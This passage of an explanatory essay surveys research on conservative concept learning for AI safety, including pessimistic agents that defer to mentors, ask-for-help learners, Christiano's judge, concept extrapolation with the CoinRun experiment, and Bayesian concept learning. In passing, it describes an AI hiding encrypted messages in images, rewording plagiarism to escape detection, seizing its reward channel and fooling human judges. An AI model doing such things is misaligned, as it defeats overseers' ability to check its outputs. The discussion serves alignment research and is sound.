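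Ideally, a learner would notice when the world contains patterns that none of its rules can capture. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) developed a version of KWIK that handles some of these cases. According to Taylor and colleagues, its weakness is that the number of questions may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the candidate rules are linear. They added that researchers had efficient algorithms for ordinary KWIK learning only when the candidates were simple, such as a small finite list or linear rules with few dimensions. A category like "acceptable plan" is very unlikely to be that simple.

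People's answers also vary. If a person approves the same kind of plan on some days and not on others, one answer doesn't eliminate any rule for certain. Li and colleagues give a formula for learning an unknown probability from yes-or-no answers. For just one kind of case, it requires 738 questions to estimate the probability within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

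Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply a similar idea to a reward-seeking agent that acts in the world. Instead of a list of rules, the agent has a very large set of world models, each of which predicts the observations and reward that would follow from a given action. The agent assigns each model a probability, which it updates as it learns. To choose an action, it takes models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the plan with the highest expected reward in the worst case among those models.

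Suppose the agent can make a burrito in a kitchen or with a nanomachine, and it has only three models.

| World model | Probability | Expected reward, kitchen | Expected reward, nanomachine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomachines work very well | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Nanomachines work fairly well | 0.27 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Nanomachines cause a disaster | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary agent would average over all three models, get about 0.85 for the nanomachine, and use it. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only the two most probable models, whose probabilities add up to 0.97. The nanomachine's worst result is then 0.8, so this agent uses it too. With β at 0.98, the agent must also consider the model that predicts a disaster. The nanomachine's worst result drops to 0, so the agent goes to the kitchen.

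An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a human or an existing policy known to be safe. At each step the agent can let the mentor choose the action. To decide whether to defer, it randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor's behavior, favoring more probable models, and estimates how well the mentor would do. The agent defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every plan available to it has a worst-case reward of zero.

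Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. With probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

the agent will never be the one to make E happen for the first time. Here w is the probability that the agent initially gave to one particular model. This model matches the real world exactly until E happens, after which it predicts zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, the model predicts everything as well as the truth does, so no observation can count against it. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent will either do something else or defer to the mentor.

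The designers don't need to define E, or even to think of it. They need to know only an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognise the event. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead". Yudkowsky hoped that a narrow boundary would provide this advantage, and the paper proves that its own approach does.

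The proof requires the real world to be among the agent's models, just as the true rule must be on a KWIK learner's list, although the agent's set of models can be large enough to include every world that a computer could simulate. The level of pessimism may also have to be extreme. If w is one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. The guarantee also covers only the first occurrence of E. If a mentor causes E, the guarantee no longer applies, so the agent could cause it again.

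Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance of it deferring falls towards zero. They can't say how long either takes. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. If the agent is pessimistic enough, though, it probably never takes an action the mentor would never take.

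Nobody can build this agent as described. It would have to track the probabilities of a huge number of world models and find the best plan against the worst of them, which Cohen says is "definitely not tractable" in general. He suggests an approximation in which an adversary searches for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. He admits that approximations might lose the safety guarantee, and that the agent might not be very useful if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. A commenter on his post pointed out that such an agent would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances.

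### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

A more recent series of papers replaces the set of world models with a measure of similarity. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that has to learn while it works. In each of T rounds, it faces a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error. The agent's score is its chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe. It never observes an action's chance of catastrophe directly and learns only from the mentor.

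To learn anything about a new situation, the agent has to assume that it resembles old ones. Plaut and colleagues call their version of this assumption local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, they assume that for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. In other words, if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for instance, probably calls for the same treatment as a 3.1 mm spot.

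This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches certainty as the number of rounds T grows, even if its mentor would never cause one. Their example is a world divided into many small regions, where the right action in one region gives no clue to the right action in the next. An agent that rarely asks must guess in most of these regions, and the small risks from its guesses accumulate.

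They get a positive result by also assuming that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in settings where no catastrophe is possible. Their algorithm mostly follows a standard method, which gives more weight to policies that have matched the mentor's past answers. Before acting, it looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor recommended the same action. If the nearest one is too far from the current situation, it asks the mentor. The standard method keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. This closely resembles a conservative concept boundary, because the agent acts alone only where it has a close precedent and otherwise asks a person.

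In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to an agent that must also earn reward where its actions have lasting effects. They illustrate the difficulty with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, and trying one may leave it with low reward permanently. Some earlier theory avoided this problem by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position, so an agent already stuck with low reward would count as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead compare it with a mentor who starts in the same place and may have ended up somewhere better. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

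How quickly this happens depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. In the part of their work that deals only with avoiding catastrophe, the limits on the agent's total added risk and on the share of steps on which it asks both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and a logarithmic term. The table gives this factor after a million steps and the number of steps needed for it to fall to 0.1.

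| Dimensions (n) | Factor after a million steps | Steps needed for a factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

These are worst-case limits, and an agent may do much better in an easier environment. But the terms left out of the table don't improve the limits, since one of them can also grow exponentially with n. A useful description of a kitchen, let alone of the plans a capable AI might consider in one, surely has more than ten dimensions. For such domains, the theorem shows that an agent could eventually become both safe and self-sufficient, but it doesn't guarantee that this would happen within any period that matters to people.

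The agent also needs a way to measure how far a new situation is from the nearest relevant old one. Plaut and colleagues require only a detector for this distance, which they consider far from trivial but easier than fully describing which features matter. If the detector ignored ricin, a poisoned burrito would look familiar, and the agent wouldn't ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) addresses the related question of when to abstain in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain, possibly unbounded rewards.

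### When the person cannot judge

All these methods assume that the person's answer is useful. Frequent questions cause delay and fatigue, and Yudkowsky also warns that flagging unusual steps would have "the standard problems with user checking". The cases an AI flags are unfamiliar to it, and they may be just as unfamiliar to the user. Someone who has eaten burritos for years may not know whether one built by a nanomachine is safe.

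A wrong answer can do lasting damage. If the chilli robot's owner carelessly approves six chillies when the real limit is five, the robot permanently deletes the true rule. The owner would do better to admit being unsure. The robot could then leave the burrito unmade, as a conservative system would have done anyway. But that answer eliminates no rules, so the limit of seven questions no longer holds, and the robot may keep asking about cases that nobody can settle.

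Consulting a more intelligent evaluator, of the kind Christiano hopes to provide, may not help either. Taylor and colleagues point out that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. A system that writes novels could plagiarise one and reword it enough to defeat a text search, and a reader far more intelligent than the system might not notice. In a more extreme example, a system draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in parts of the image data that ought to be random. An overseer without the key has no effective way to tell these pictures from ordinary ones.

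Christiano has suggested training the system to submit a report with each action to help the overseer assess it. The novelist would list the books it had borrowed from, and training would reward an informative report even when the report lowered the novel's score. This might well work for plagiarism, which people already know to look for. Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone knows what such reports should contain in general, since they would also have to reveal offences that the designers had not considered, which is also the problem with forbidden lists.

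Cohen and Hutter accept that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but they argue that such a sequence may be so complicated that people can trust the mentor not to carry it out by accident. Their agent therefore lets the mentor act instead of asking the mentor to approve its plans. The agents that Plaut and colleagues describe likewise ask for a demonstration. This means asking a person how they would make a burrito rather than whether a nanomachine is safe, and most people can answer the question about the burrito.

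This is a good reply to the objection, but it gives up part of the purpose of flagging, because a mentor who makes the burrito by hand never considers whether the nanomachine would have been the better choice. Handing over control also works only if the mentor can handle the situation, which is doubtful if the nanomachine is already running. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

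## The case for letting the AI learn how far a label reaches

An agent that asks for help whenever it lacks a precedent never has to trust its own judgement about new cases. Some researchers would prefer to train that judgement, without building in a preference for narrow rules. Christiano would have a judge score what the AI makes. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who founded the company Aligned AI, want the AI to work out the ways a label could extend to new conditions, then choose between them.

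### A judge in place of a narrow boundary

In *It seems critical to distinguish*, a comment on Arbital's article about conservatism, Christiano (2016) separated two versions of the burrito problem. In the first, people show an AI some burritos and hope that it extends the word to new objects as they intended. Christiano felt "hopeless" about this version. In the second, people have a test for burritos that they can run, and a burrito is whatever the test would accept given enough time. The test settles what the label covers, so the remaining worry is that the AI will misjudge what would pass.

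Christiano thought the AI could learn to avoid those mistakes by itself. Suppose it earns a reward whenever its burrito passes, and the concept "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn. An AI that learns this concept can make definite burritos, which reliably earn the reward. Training therefore favours an AI that sticks to definite burritos, even if nobody designed it to be cautious.

Suppose a burrito that passes earns 1 point and one that fails loses 100. An unusual burrito with a 95% chance of passing has an expected score of about −4, while an ordinary one with a 99.9% chance has an expected score of about 0.9, so the AI makes the ordinary one. If a failed burrito scored 0 instead, the expected scores would be 0.95 and 0.999, and a small saving on ingredients could lead the AI to make the unusual one.

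A heavy penalty made no difference in the number game, but it matters here because the judge also scores the new objects the AI makes.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build such a judge. In his reply to Christiano, he suggested that extending a concept cautiously from sample burritos should be much simpler than defining an ideal test. Such a test would probably have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a machine that the AI could not tamper with. If the AI could seize control of the reward channel, it wouldn't need to make burritos. If the machine's builders didn't know about some poison, the AI could put it in a burrito without losing reward.

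These objections apply to the judge, not to Christiano's claim about learning. Christiano accepted that building a good enough judge would require solving several big research problems. He found Yudkowsky's worry about mistakes less convincing because he thought there was a strong case for letting the learning algorithm handle them.

### How strong the judge has to be

Christiano thought the key question was whether the judge must be extremely powerful or only modestly more powerful than the AI that makes the burritos. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but he thought a modest advantage would probably be enough. The judge might need to check only about 1% of burritos. It could then use 50 times as much computation on each check as the AI uses to make a burrito, and checking would add only about 50% to the computation used to make them all.

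Rare checks can shape what an AI learns, as long as it can't tell which burritos the judge will check. But they offer little protection against a single disaster, since a poisoned burrito has a 99% chance of going out unchecked. The AI would have to make 69 poisoned burritos before the judge had an even chance of checking at least one. Christiano's arithmetic is therefore more convincing for training, where people can discard bad burritos, than for use, where people eat them. Extra computation may also fail to reveal a poison if detecting it would take an experiment that nobody has run.

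Christiano didn't think people could simply ask the judge to evaluate the burrito. He expected to find some strategy that would let the judge win, and he called this the biggest open problem for his approach. The exchange ended without agreement on how powerful the judge would have to be.

### Making the most likely burrito

Christiano's other suggestion is to make whatever is most likely to be a burrito. Suppose the approved burritos were fresh, and the AI considers two rules. It assigns a 60% probability to a rule that accepts anything at least as fresh as the approved burritos, and 40% to a rule that accepts only burritos about as fresh as those. An extraordinarily fresh burrito then has a 60% chance of counting, while one about as fresh as the approved burritos is certain to count because both rules accept it. The AI therefore makes the second burrito, without any built-in preference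 for narrow rules.

This works only if the AI has thought of the second rule. Christiano acknowledged that his approach depends on having a good probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean, and he said the same of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky also worried that the AI might learn how people classify burritos and then show them a weird object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain that it is a burrito.

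Suppose people would be 97% sure that an ordinary burrito is a burrito and 100% sure that the weird object is one, although it really isn't. If p is the probability that "burrito" means whatever people call a burrito, the weird object scores p and the ordinary burrito scores 1 − 0.03p. The weird object scores higher once p exceeds about 0.97. That is a high threshold, but p could reach it if all the AI's evidence consists of people's verdicts, because a rule that predicts those verdicts will fit the evidence perfectly, including people's errors.

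Yudkowsky thought it might be easier to build in narrowness directly than to rely on the AI to consider enough hypotheses, at least for systems not far beyond human ability.

### Extending a concept when its features come apart

Armstrong and Gorman use an approach called concept extrapolation to work on the version of the problem that made Christiano feel hopeless, in which the AI has to extend a label from examples without a definitive test. Armstrong explains the approach to Daniel Filan in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Some concepts extend in only one sensible way. For example, a car painted a new colour is still a car. Other concepts split, as the everyday idea of temperature did when it led both to a quantity in physics (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and to the study of how people feel heat.

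*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, which introduces a set of test images from Aligned AI, opens with the question of what an AI trained on data about adults should do when it encounters a child. This is a hard case for conservatism. Applying a label narrowly is a cautious default when the label gives permission, such as "food" for a cook or "acceptable plan", but it is reckless when the label gives protection, such as "person to keep safe", because the AI could harm people it fails to recognise.

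Armstrong makes a similar point with one of his favourite examples. He thinks the statement that "all men are created equal" led fairly directly to votes for women. A rule that stayed as close as possible to its original intent would have continued to deny women the vote.

A defender of conservatism could reply that the AI should apply the narrow boundary to plans rather than to people. The AI would then flag a plan involving a child because no approved plan had involved one. That would help if the AI's measure of resemblance treats the difference between a child and an adult as important.

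### Happy faces and double digits

Armstrong's main example uses pictures of faces with a word written on them. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has "happy" on it and every other face has "sad". An AI rewarded according to these labels doesn't need to distinguish the expression from the word. Later, it encounters unlabelled pictures in which the two don't match, such as an unsmiling face with "happy" on it. The algorithm is then supposed to produce two candidate rules that both fit every labelled picture, one based on the expression and one on the word.

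A conservative concept would probably require both features, so it would exclude every mixed picture. Concept extrapolation keeps the rules separate, so the AI can label the mixed pictures correctly if it later chooses the right rule.

The AI also needs a way to decide which candidates to consider. Armstrong illustrates this with pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other. A zero above a zero has the label "zero", and a one above a one has the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use any small piece of either digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero. Unlabelled pictures narrow the choice. If many of them show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they mix the left and right halves of digits, other features matter.

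Aligned AI's algorithm, ACE, is proprietary. DivDis, a published method with a similar aim, trains one model with several outputs and penalises them when their predictions on unlabelled data share information. This pushes the outputs to learn different rules.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says the group started with images because they were easiest. He says fairly standard training methods were enough to produce the candidates, which hadn't been clear beforehand. In a 2022 comment, he called the results on the faces "a bit simplistic" but thought they were the best in the world at extending reward functions.

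### Choosing between the candidates

In concept extrapolation, Armstrong considers getting the right candidate onto the list more important than asking a human which candidate is right. He calls asking a human a "stopgap" for current systems and expects it to fail eventually. Suppose an AI has learned from videos of happy people. The rule that fits best is to produce more such videos. Armstrong strongly believes that a rule about actual happy people would rank not far below it, because an AI with a good model of the world would find it much easier to connect the videos to human happiness than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he has not proved this.

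If both rules are on the list, the AI can combine them cautiously. One method Armstrong mentions is to add the logarithms of the values that the rules on the list assign to an outcome. An outcome that is nearly worthless under any one rule then gets a very low total, so the AI looks for outcomes that are reasonably good under all of them.

Filan objected that some candidates contradict each other. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so the world is always in a state that no example covers. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might go on wanting one, or might want a low one once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Both candidates fit everything the person has done so far, but after that point no outcome satisfies both.

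Armstrong answered that his cautious combination was a placeholder, and that an AI should ignore sudden reversals unless people's behaviour suggests them. He compared this to induction in science, where people also disregard strange hypotheses that fit all past observations. The AI could favour simpler rules and consider what people say about how their values should change.

The answer is sensible, but it means concept extrapolation has a built-in bias too. It favours rules that stay the same when an apparently irrelevant feature of the world changes, whereas conservatism favours rules that cover few cases. Both approaches need a way to identify irrelevant features.

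### The CoinRun experiment

Aligned AI also tested its method on an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, use this game to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Let R be the intended reward, R′ a different reward, π the agent's behaviour, and πᴿ and πᴿ′ the behaviours that would earn the most of each. The agent misgeneralises if

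in training: π ≈ πᴿ′ ≈ πᴿ

in new environments: π ≈ πᴿ′, but π is not close to πᴿ

Here R rewards the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end.

Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. Their ACE agent had the same kind of initial training, then explored 50 of the rearranged levels without any reward information. It used the images it collected to produce two candidate rewards, which matched "go right" and "get the coin".

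A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two candidates. In another version, a person looked at two images, one typical of each candidate, and picked the one that showed success. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the rearranged levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. A baseline agent ran and jumped to the right at random.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
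|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The standard agent mostly picked up coins that were on its way. In one level it missed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. This is good evidence that the ACE agent had learned a different goal, not just how to avoid monsters.

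But the best result needed a person's help, so the prudent agent's 65.42% is the fairer measure of what the AI did alone. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained on the true reward in the rearranged levels, so it is hard to tell how many of the remaining failures came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from monsters and lava.

The ACE agent also explored the new conditions before it had to decide what counted as success. Fifty failed games do no harm, but an AI couldn't safely test fifty nanomachines to find out what "acceptable" means for them. Armstrong hopes an AI's model of the world could replace such trials, but the experiment did not test this.

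In Fortune, Kahn (2023) reported the company's claim of a breakthrough but added the caution "if it holds up". Armstrong and colleagues themselves describe success in one test environment as "a good start". They also cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that various methods for improving generalisation hardly beat a simple baseline on image data. The CoinRun result is from 2023 and comes from a small game-playing agent, so it is weak evidence of how today's language models extend labels.

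### Soares's objection

In a July 2022 post arguing that alignment plans miss the hard parts of the problem, Nate Soares of MIRI criticised concept extrapolation along with several other approaches. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's capabilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to humans, who were selected by evolution for leaving descendants but became capable enough to invent birth control.

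Soares's main takeaway from an email exchange with Armstrong and Gorman was that they wanted image classifiers to ask for labels on ambiguous data. For example, a classifier meant to detect collapsed lungs might instead detect the chest drains doctors use to treat them. Soares thought asking for labels was worth implementing and that it would be embarrassing not to try it. But he thought it would help only if people could already make a highly capable AI pursue a concept of their choosing, and he didn't see how work on image classifiers would show them how to do that. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator.

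Gorman agreed that aligning a highly capable AI is not just a larger version of making classifiers reliable. She argued that researchers still need a smaller version of the problem to study now, and she hoped some of the methods would carry over. Armstrong replied that Soares had misunderstood the aim. He wrote that asking is a minor part of the method, and that the priority is to generate candidates that include at least one humans could survive. If humans could survive none of the candidates, no way of choosing between them will help. When an AI's model of the world changes, its reward function should change at the same time, so that any gain in capability also brings a change in its goals.

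Armstrong's reply corrects the description of his method, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Soares wants to know what would keep a much more capable AI pursuing the right candidate, even if that candidate is on the list and the AI selects it. Armstrong says he intends to solve this problem, but neither the faces nor CoinRun tests it. One commenter on Soares's post thought a sharp left turn was unlikely, which would make the gap less serious.

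The objection also applies to conservatism, because people would still have to make a highly capable AI keep to the narrow boundary that Yudkowsky proposes.

### How reliable the extension has to be

Anyone who leaves out a preference for narrow rules has to show that the AI still extends labels to new cases reliably enough. Christiano's approach requires a judge that can catch the AI's bad outputs and a learner that makes few serious mistakes between checks. Armstrong and Gorman's approach requires the AI to have the right rule among its candidates and to choose it, including in conditions it cannot safely explore first.

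An AI that handles 1,000 new cases a day and wrongly extends a label once in 10,000 cases makes about one mistake every ten days. People could accept that rate if the mistakes made burritos too salty, but not if they made them poisonous.

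## Can "narrow but not too narrow" be defined?

A narrow boundary looks attractive again when wrongly extending a label could poison someone, but designers have to define it before a machine can learn it. Taylor and colleagues say that conservative concepts should match people's intuitions about conservatism, but they are unsure whether such concepts are a natural kind, meaning a group whose members share more than a name. If they are, different reasonable definitions should give roughly the same boundary. Several formal definitions of a narrow category already exist, most devised for other purposes, so researchers can compare them.

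### Penalising false positives

Commenters on Arbital proposed the most direct definition, a simple classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. But as Yudkowsky replied, the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, and a penalty measured only on the answered numbers is not enough to choose between the four rules.

A penalty can still work if it applies to cases without labels. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100, and a rule's score is its length plus a weight w for every number it admits beyond the approved four. The best rule is the one with the lowest score. The lengths below are invented.

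| Rule | Length | Extra numbers admitted | Wins when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 1 | 46 | Below 0.05 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 3 | 5 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 to 0.67 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 6 | 0 | Above 0.67 |

Every rule scores best at some penalty weight, and nothing in the seven answers determines which weight is right. The commenters were correct that a penalty can produce a conservative concept, but somebody has to decide how large it should be.

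### The most specific rule that fits

An older definition uses no weight. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, explains it with the example of Aldo, who enjoys his favourite water sport only on some days. Six attributes describe each day. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and the other five attributes have two values each, which makes 96 kinds of day. For each attribute, a candidate rule either requires a particular value or allows any value.

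The Find-S algorithm starts with a rule that accepts no days. Whenever the rule excludes a day that Aldo enjoyed, the algorithm loosens it just enough to include that day.

| Sky | Air | Humidity | Wind | Water | Forecast | Enjoyed? | Change to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Warm | Normal | Strong | Warm | Same | Yes | Accepts exactly this kind of day |
| Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Warm | Same | Yes | Now allows any humidity |
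| Rainy | Cold | High | Strong | Warm | Change | No | None |
| Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Cool | Change | Yes | Now allows any water and any forecast |

The final rule accepts sunny, warm days with a strong wind, which covers 8 of the 96 kinds. Five broader rules also fit all four days. The broadest are "any sunny day", which covers 32 kinds, and "any warm day", which covers 48. Mitchell calls the full set of fitting rules the version space.

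Find-S ignores the day Aldo didn't enjoy, but it still can't make a false positive if the labels are correct and the true rule is among the candidates. The true rule is then one of the rules that accept every day Aldo enjoyed. Find-S picks the most specific of these rules, which accepts only days that all the others accept too. The true rule therefore accepts every day that this rule accepts.

This argument needs a single most specific rule. There is always one if the candidates are closed under intersection, meaning that the cases shared by any two candidates also form a candidate. Suppose people are healthy if their cholesterol and insulin both lie within certain unknown limits. On a chart of the two measurements, each candidate rule is an upright rectangle, and the overlap of two upright rectangles is another one. The most specific rule is the smallest rectangle around the patients known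 to be healthy. The true rectangle contains all those patients, so it contains the smallest rectangle too. A learner that uses the smallest rectangle will wrongly reject healthy people who fall outside it, but it will never accept anyone who is ill.

For rectangles, this rule also covers exactly the cases that every fitting rule accepts, which is what Taylor and colleagues meant by unambiguously positive. So a system that uses this rule and one that asks a person about every disputed case would accept the same cases without help.

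The agreement does not hold for other shapes. Suppose a restaurant sells small and large burritos, and a rule can allow up to two separate ranges of weight. The approved burritos weigh 200, 300 and 500 grams. One rule allows 200 to 300 grams and exactly 500. Another allows exactly 200 grams and anything from 300 to 500. Neither rule can be narrowed without excluding an approved burrito, but only the second allows one that weighs 400 grams. The only weights both rules allow are the original three.

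A more serious failure occurs when the true rule isn't a candidate. In another of Mitchell's examples, Aldo enjoys a sunny day and a cloudy day that are alike in every other respect, but not a rainy one. No candidate can express "sunny or cloudy", so the most specific rule that covers the two good days allows any sky. It therefore accepts the rainy day, a false positive, even though that day was one of the negative examples.

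Real categories may often cause this problem. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* warns that any simple rule for a natural cluster of things may have at least one exception. "Feathered flying things" is a useful description of birds, but it leaves out penguins. A conservative system tolerates that kind of mistake, but it is supposed to prevent mistakes such as accepting a poisoned burrito because it satisfies a simple rule for burritos.

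Allowing every possible set of days as a candidate rule guarantees that the true rule is included, but it leaves the learner unable to generalize to unseen days. Mitchell's original rules can describe only 973 different sets of days, whereas the 96 kinds of day can form 2⁹⁶ sets, or about 8 × 10²⁸. With all of these as candidates, the most specific rule that fits is just a list of the approved days. A vote among the fitting rules is always tied on an unseen day, because for every rule that accepts that day, there is another that is identical except that it rejects it. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* likewise concludes that a fully general learner can't learn a concept until it has seen every possible example.

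A learner therefore needs some assumption to accept anything new. Mitchell ranks three learners by how much they assume. One that only memorises examples assumes nothing. One that answers only when all the rules that fit the examples agree assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. Find-S, which uses the narrowest fitting rule, assumes this too, and also that every case is negative unless what it knows implies otherwise. It makes the strongest assumption of the three, even though a narrow rule looks like the most modest choice. Mitchell's chapter leaves open whether a learner should prefer the most specific rule, the most general one, or something in between.

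### What random examples reveal about size

Find-S also ignores how many examples it has. Five burritos and five thousand produce the same rule if they cover the same range of weights. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Modeling of Human Concept Learning*, treats the number of examples as evidence. Suppose somebody picks n examples at random from a category, and a rule h covers |h| cases. If h is the true rule, each example had a 1/|h| chance of being picked, so the probability of getting these examples is

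P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

as long as h covers all of them, and zero otherwise. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. It favours small categories over large ones, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Applied to 3, 5, 13 and 19, with the numbers again limited to 1 to 100, it gives the following results.

| Rule | Numbers covered | Probability of the four examples |
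|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 0.00000016 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 0.00015 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 0.00042 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0.0039 |

"All odd numbers" scores badly because four random odd numbers between 1 and 100 would all be below 20 only once in 625 attempts. The bare list scores best, about nine times higher than the primes. For the primes to beat the list, a learner needs a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each rule before it sees any examples. The primes' prior must be at least 9.4 times as high as the list's.

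*Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006), a summary of Tenenbaum's doctoral thesis, gives a similar example with the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64. These are almost 5,000 times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". They are more probable still under "powers of two except 32", which also explains why 32 didn't appear, and only a prior against such unnatural rules can exclude it. In one version of the model, 40 mathematical rules share two-thirds of the prior, a fraction Tenenbaum chose by hand, and 5,050 intervals share the rest. A rule such as "even numbers" then starts out about 250 times as probable as any particular interval.

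Murphy accepts that the prior is subjective, and he shows why a learner needs one anyway. Given 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 as examples of an arithmetic rule, most people would think 400 more likely to belong than 1183. If they were told the same numbers were healthy cholesterol levels, they would think the opposite. The examples are identical, so the difference must come from what people already know about arithmetic and health.

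### Where the examples came from

The size principle doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's game as he describes it, because the player chose which numbers to ask about and learned whether each one belonged. The approved numbers may all be small only because the player asked about small numbers. All four rules predict the answers perfectly, so a narrower rule has no advantage. Tenenbaum recommends a weaker model for this situation, in which every rule that fits the answers has a likelihood of 1 and only their prior probabilities can favor one over another.

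Narrowness then has to come from how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a false positive is so much worse than a false negative that a learner should accept a number only if it is at least 95% sure that the number belongs. Suppose also that the learner gives the bare list a prior of 1% and each of the other three rules 33%. The numbers 7, 11 and 17 satisfy all three of the other rules, so each has a 99% chance of belonging, and the learner accepts them. The number 9 satisfies only two and has a 66% chance, so the learner rejects it. The resulting concept is the primes from 3 to 19, one of the two rules that Yudkowsky considered both simple and conservative. If all four rules had equal priors, 7 would have only a 75% chance, and the learner would accept nothing beyond the original list.

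An AI that proposes plans for people to approve or reject is in the same position as the player. It chooses the cases, so a hundred approvals of kitchen plans may reflect only what it chose to propose. Demonstrations by people are closer to random draws from the category, but still not very close, because people can demonstrate only what they are able to do. Human cooks have never made a burrito with a nanomachine because they have never had one. Under the size principle, the absence of such demonstrations would wrongly count as evidence that these plans are unacceptable. That mistake might be welcome in a cautious system, but it would result from the limits of what people can do rather than from a decision they had made.

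Tenenbaum also tested how people generalise by showing six people dots on a screen and asking them to guess the rectangle of healthy cholesterol and insulin levels the dots supposedly came from. Each person completed 216 trials, with 2 to 50 dots per trial. Their rectangles extended beyond the dots, especially when the dots were few or widely spread. His model fitted these results closely. The most specific rule predicts no extension, and he calls it "extremely conservative" when examples are few.

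If a conservative concept has to match people's intuitions, as Taylor and colleagues suggest, this counts against using the smallest rectangle. But the participants were trying to guess the true rectangle, and a wrong guess could not harm anyone. Tenenbaum had also told them that the dots were a random sample. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when they knew the examples were drawn at random from the category, though still not consistently.

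### How far past the examples

For a continuous quantity such as weight, the size principle yields an exact formula. Suppose five approved burritos are chosen at random, and the lightest weighs 300 grams and the heaviest 400. The category is some interval of weights that contains all five, but its size, s, is unknown. The number of examples, n, is 5, and the range they cover, r, is 100 grams. Murphy derives the formula with a prior proportional to 1/s, which favours no particular scale.

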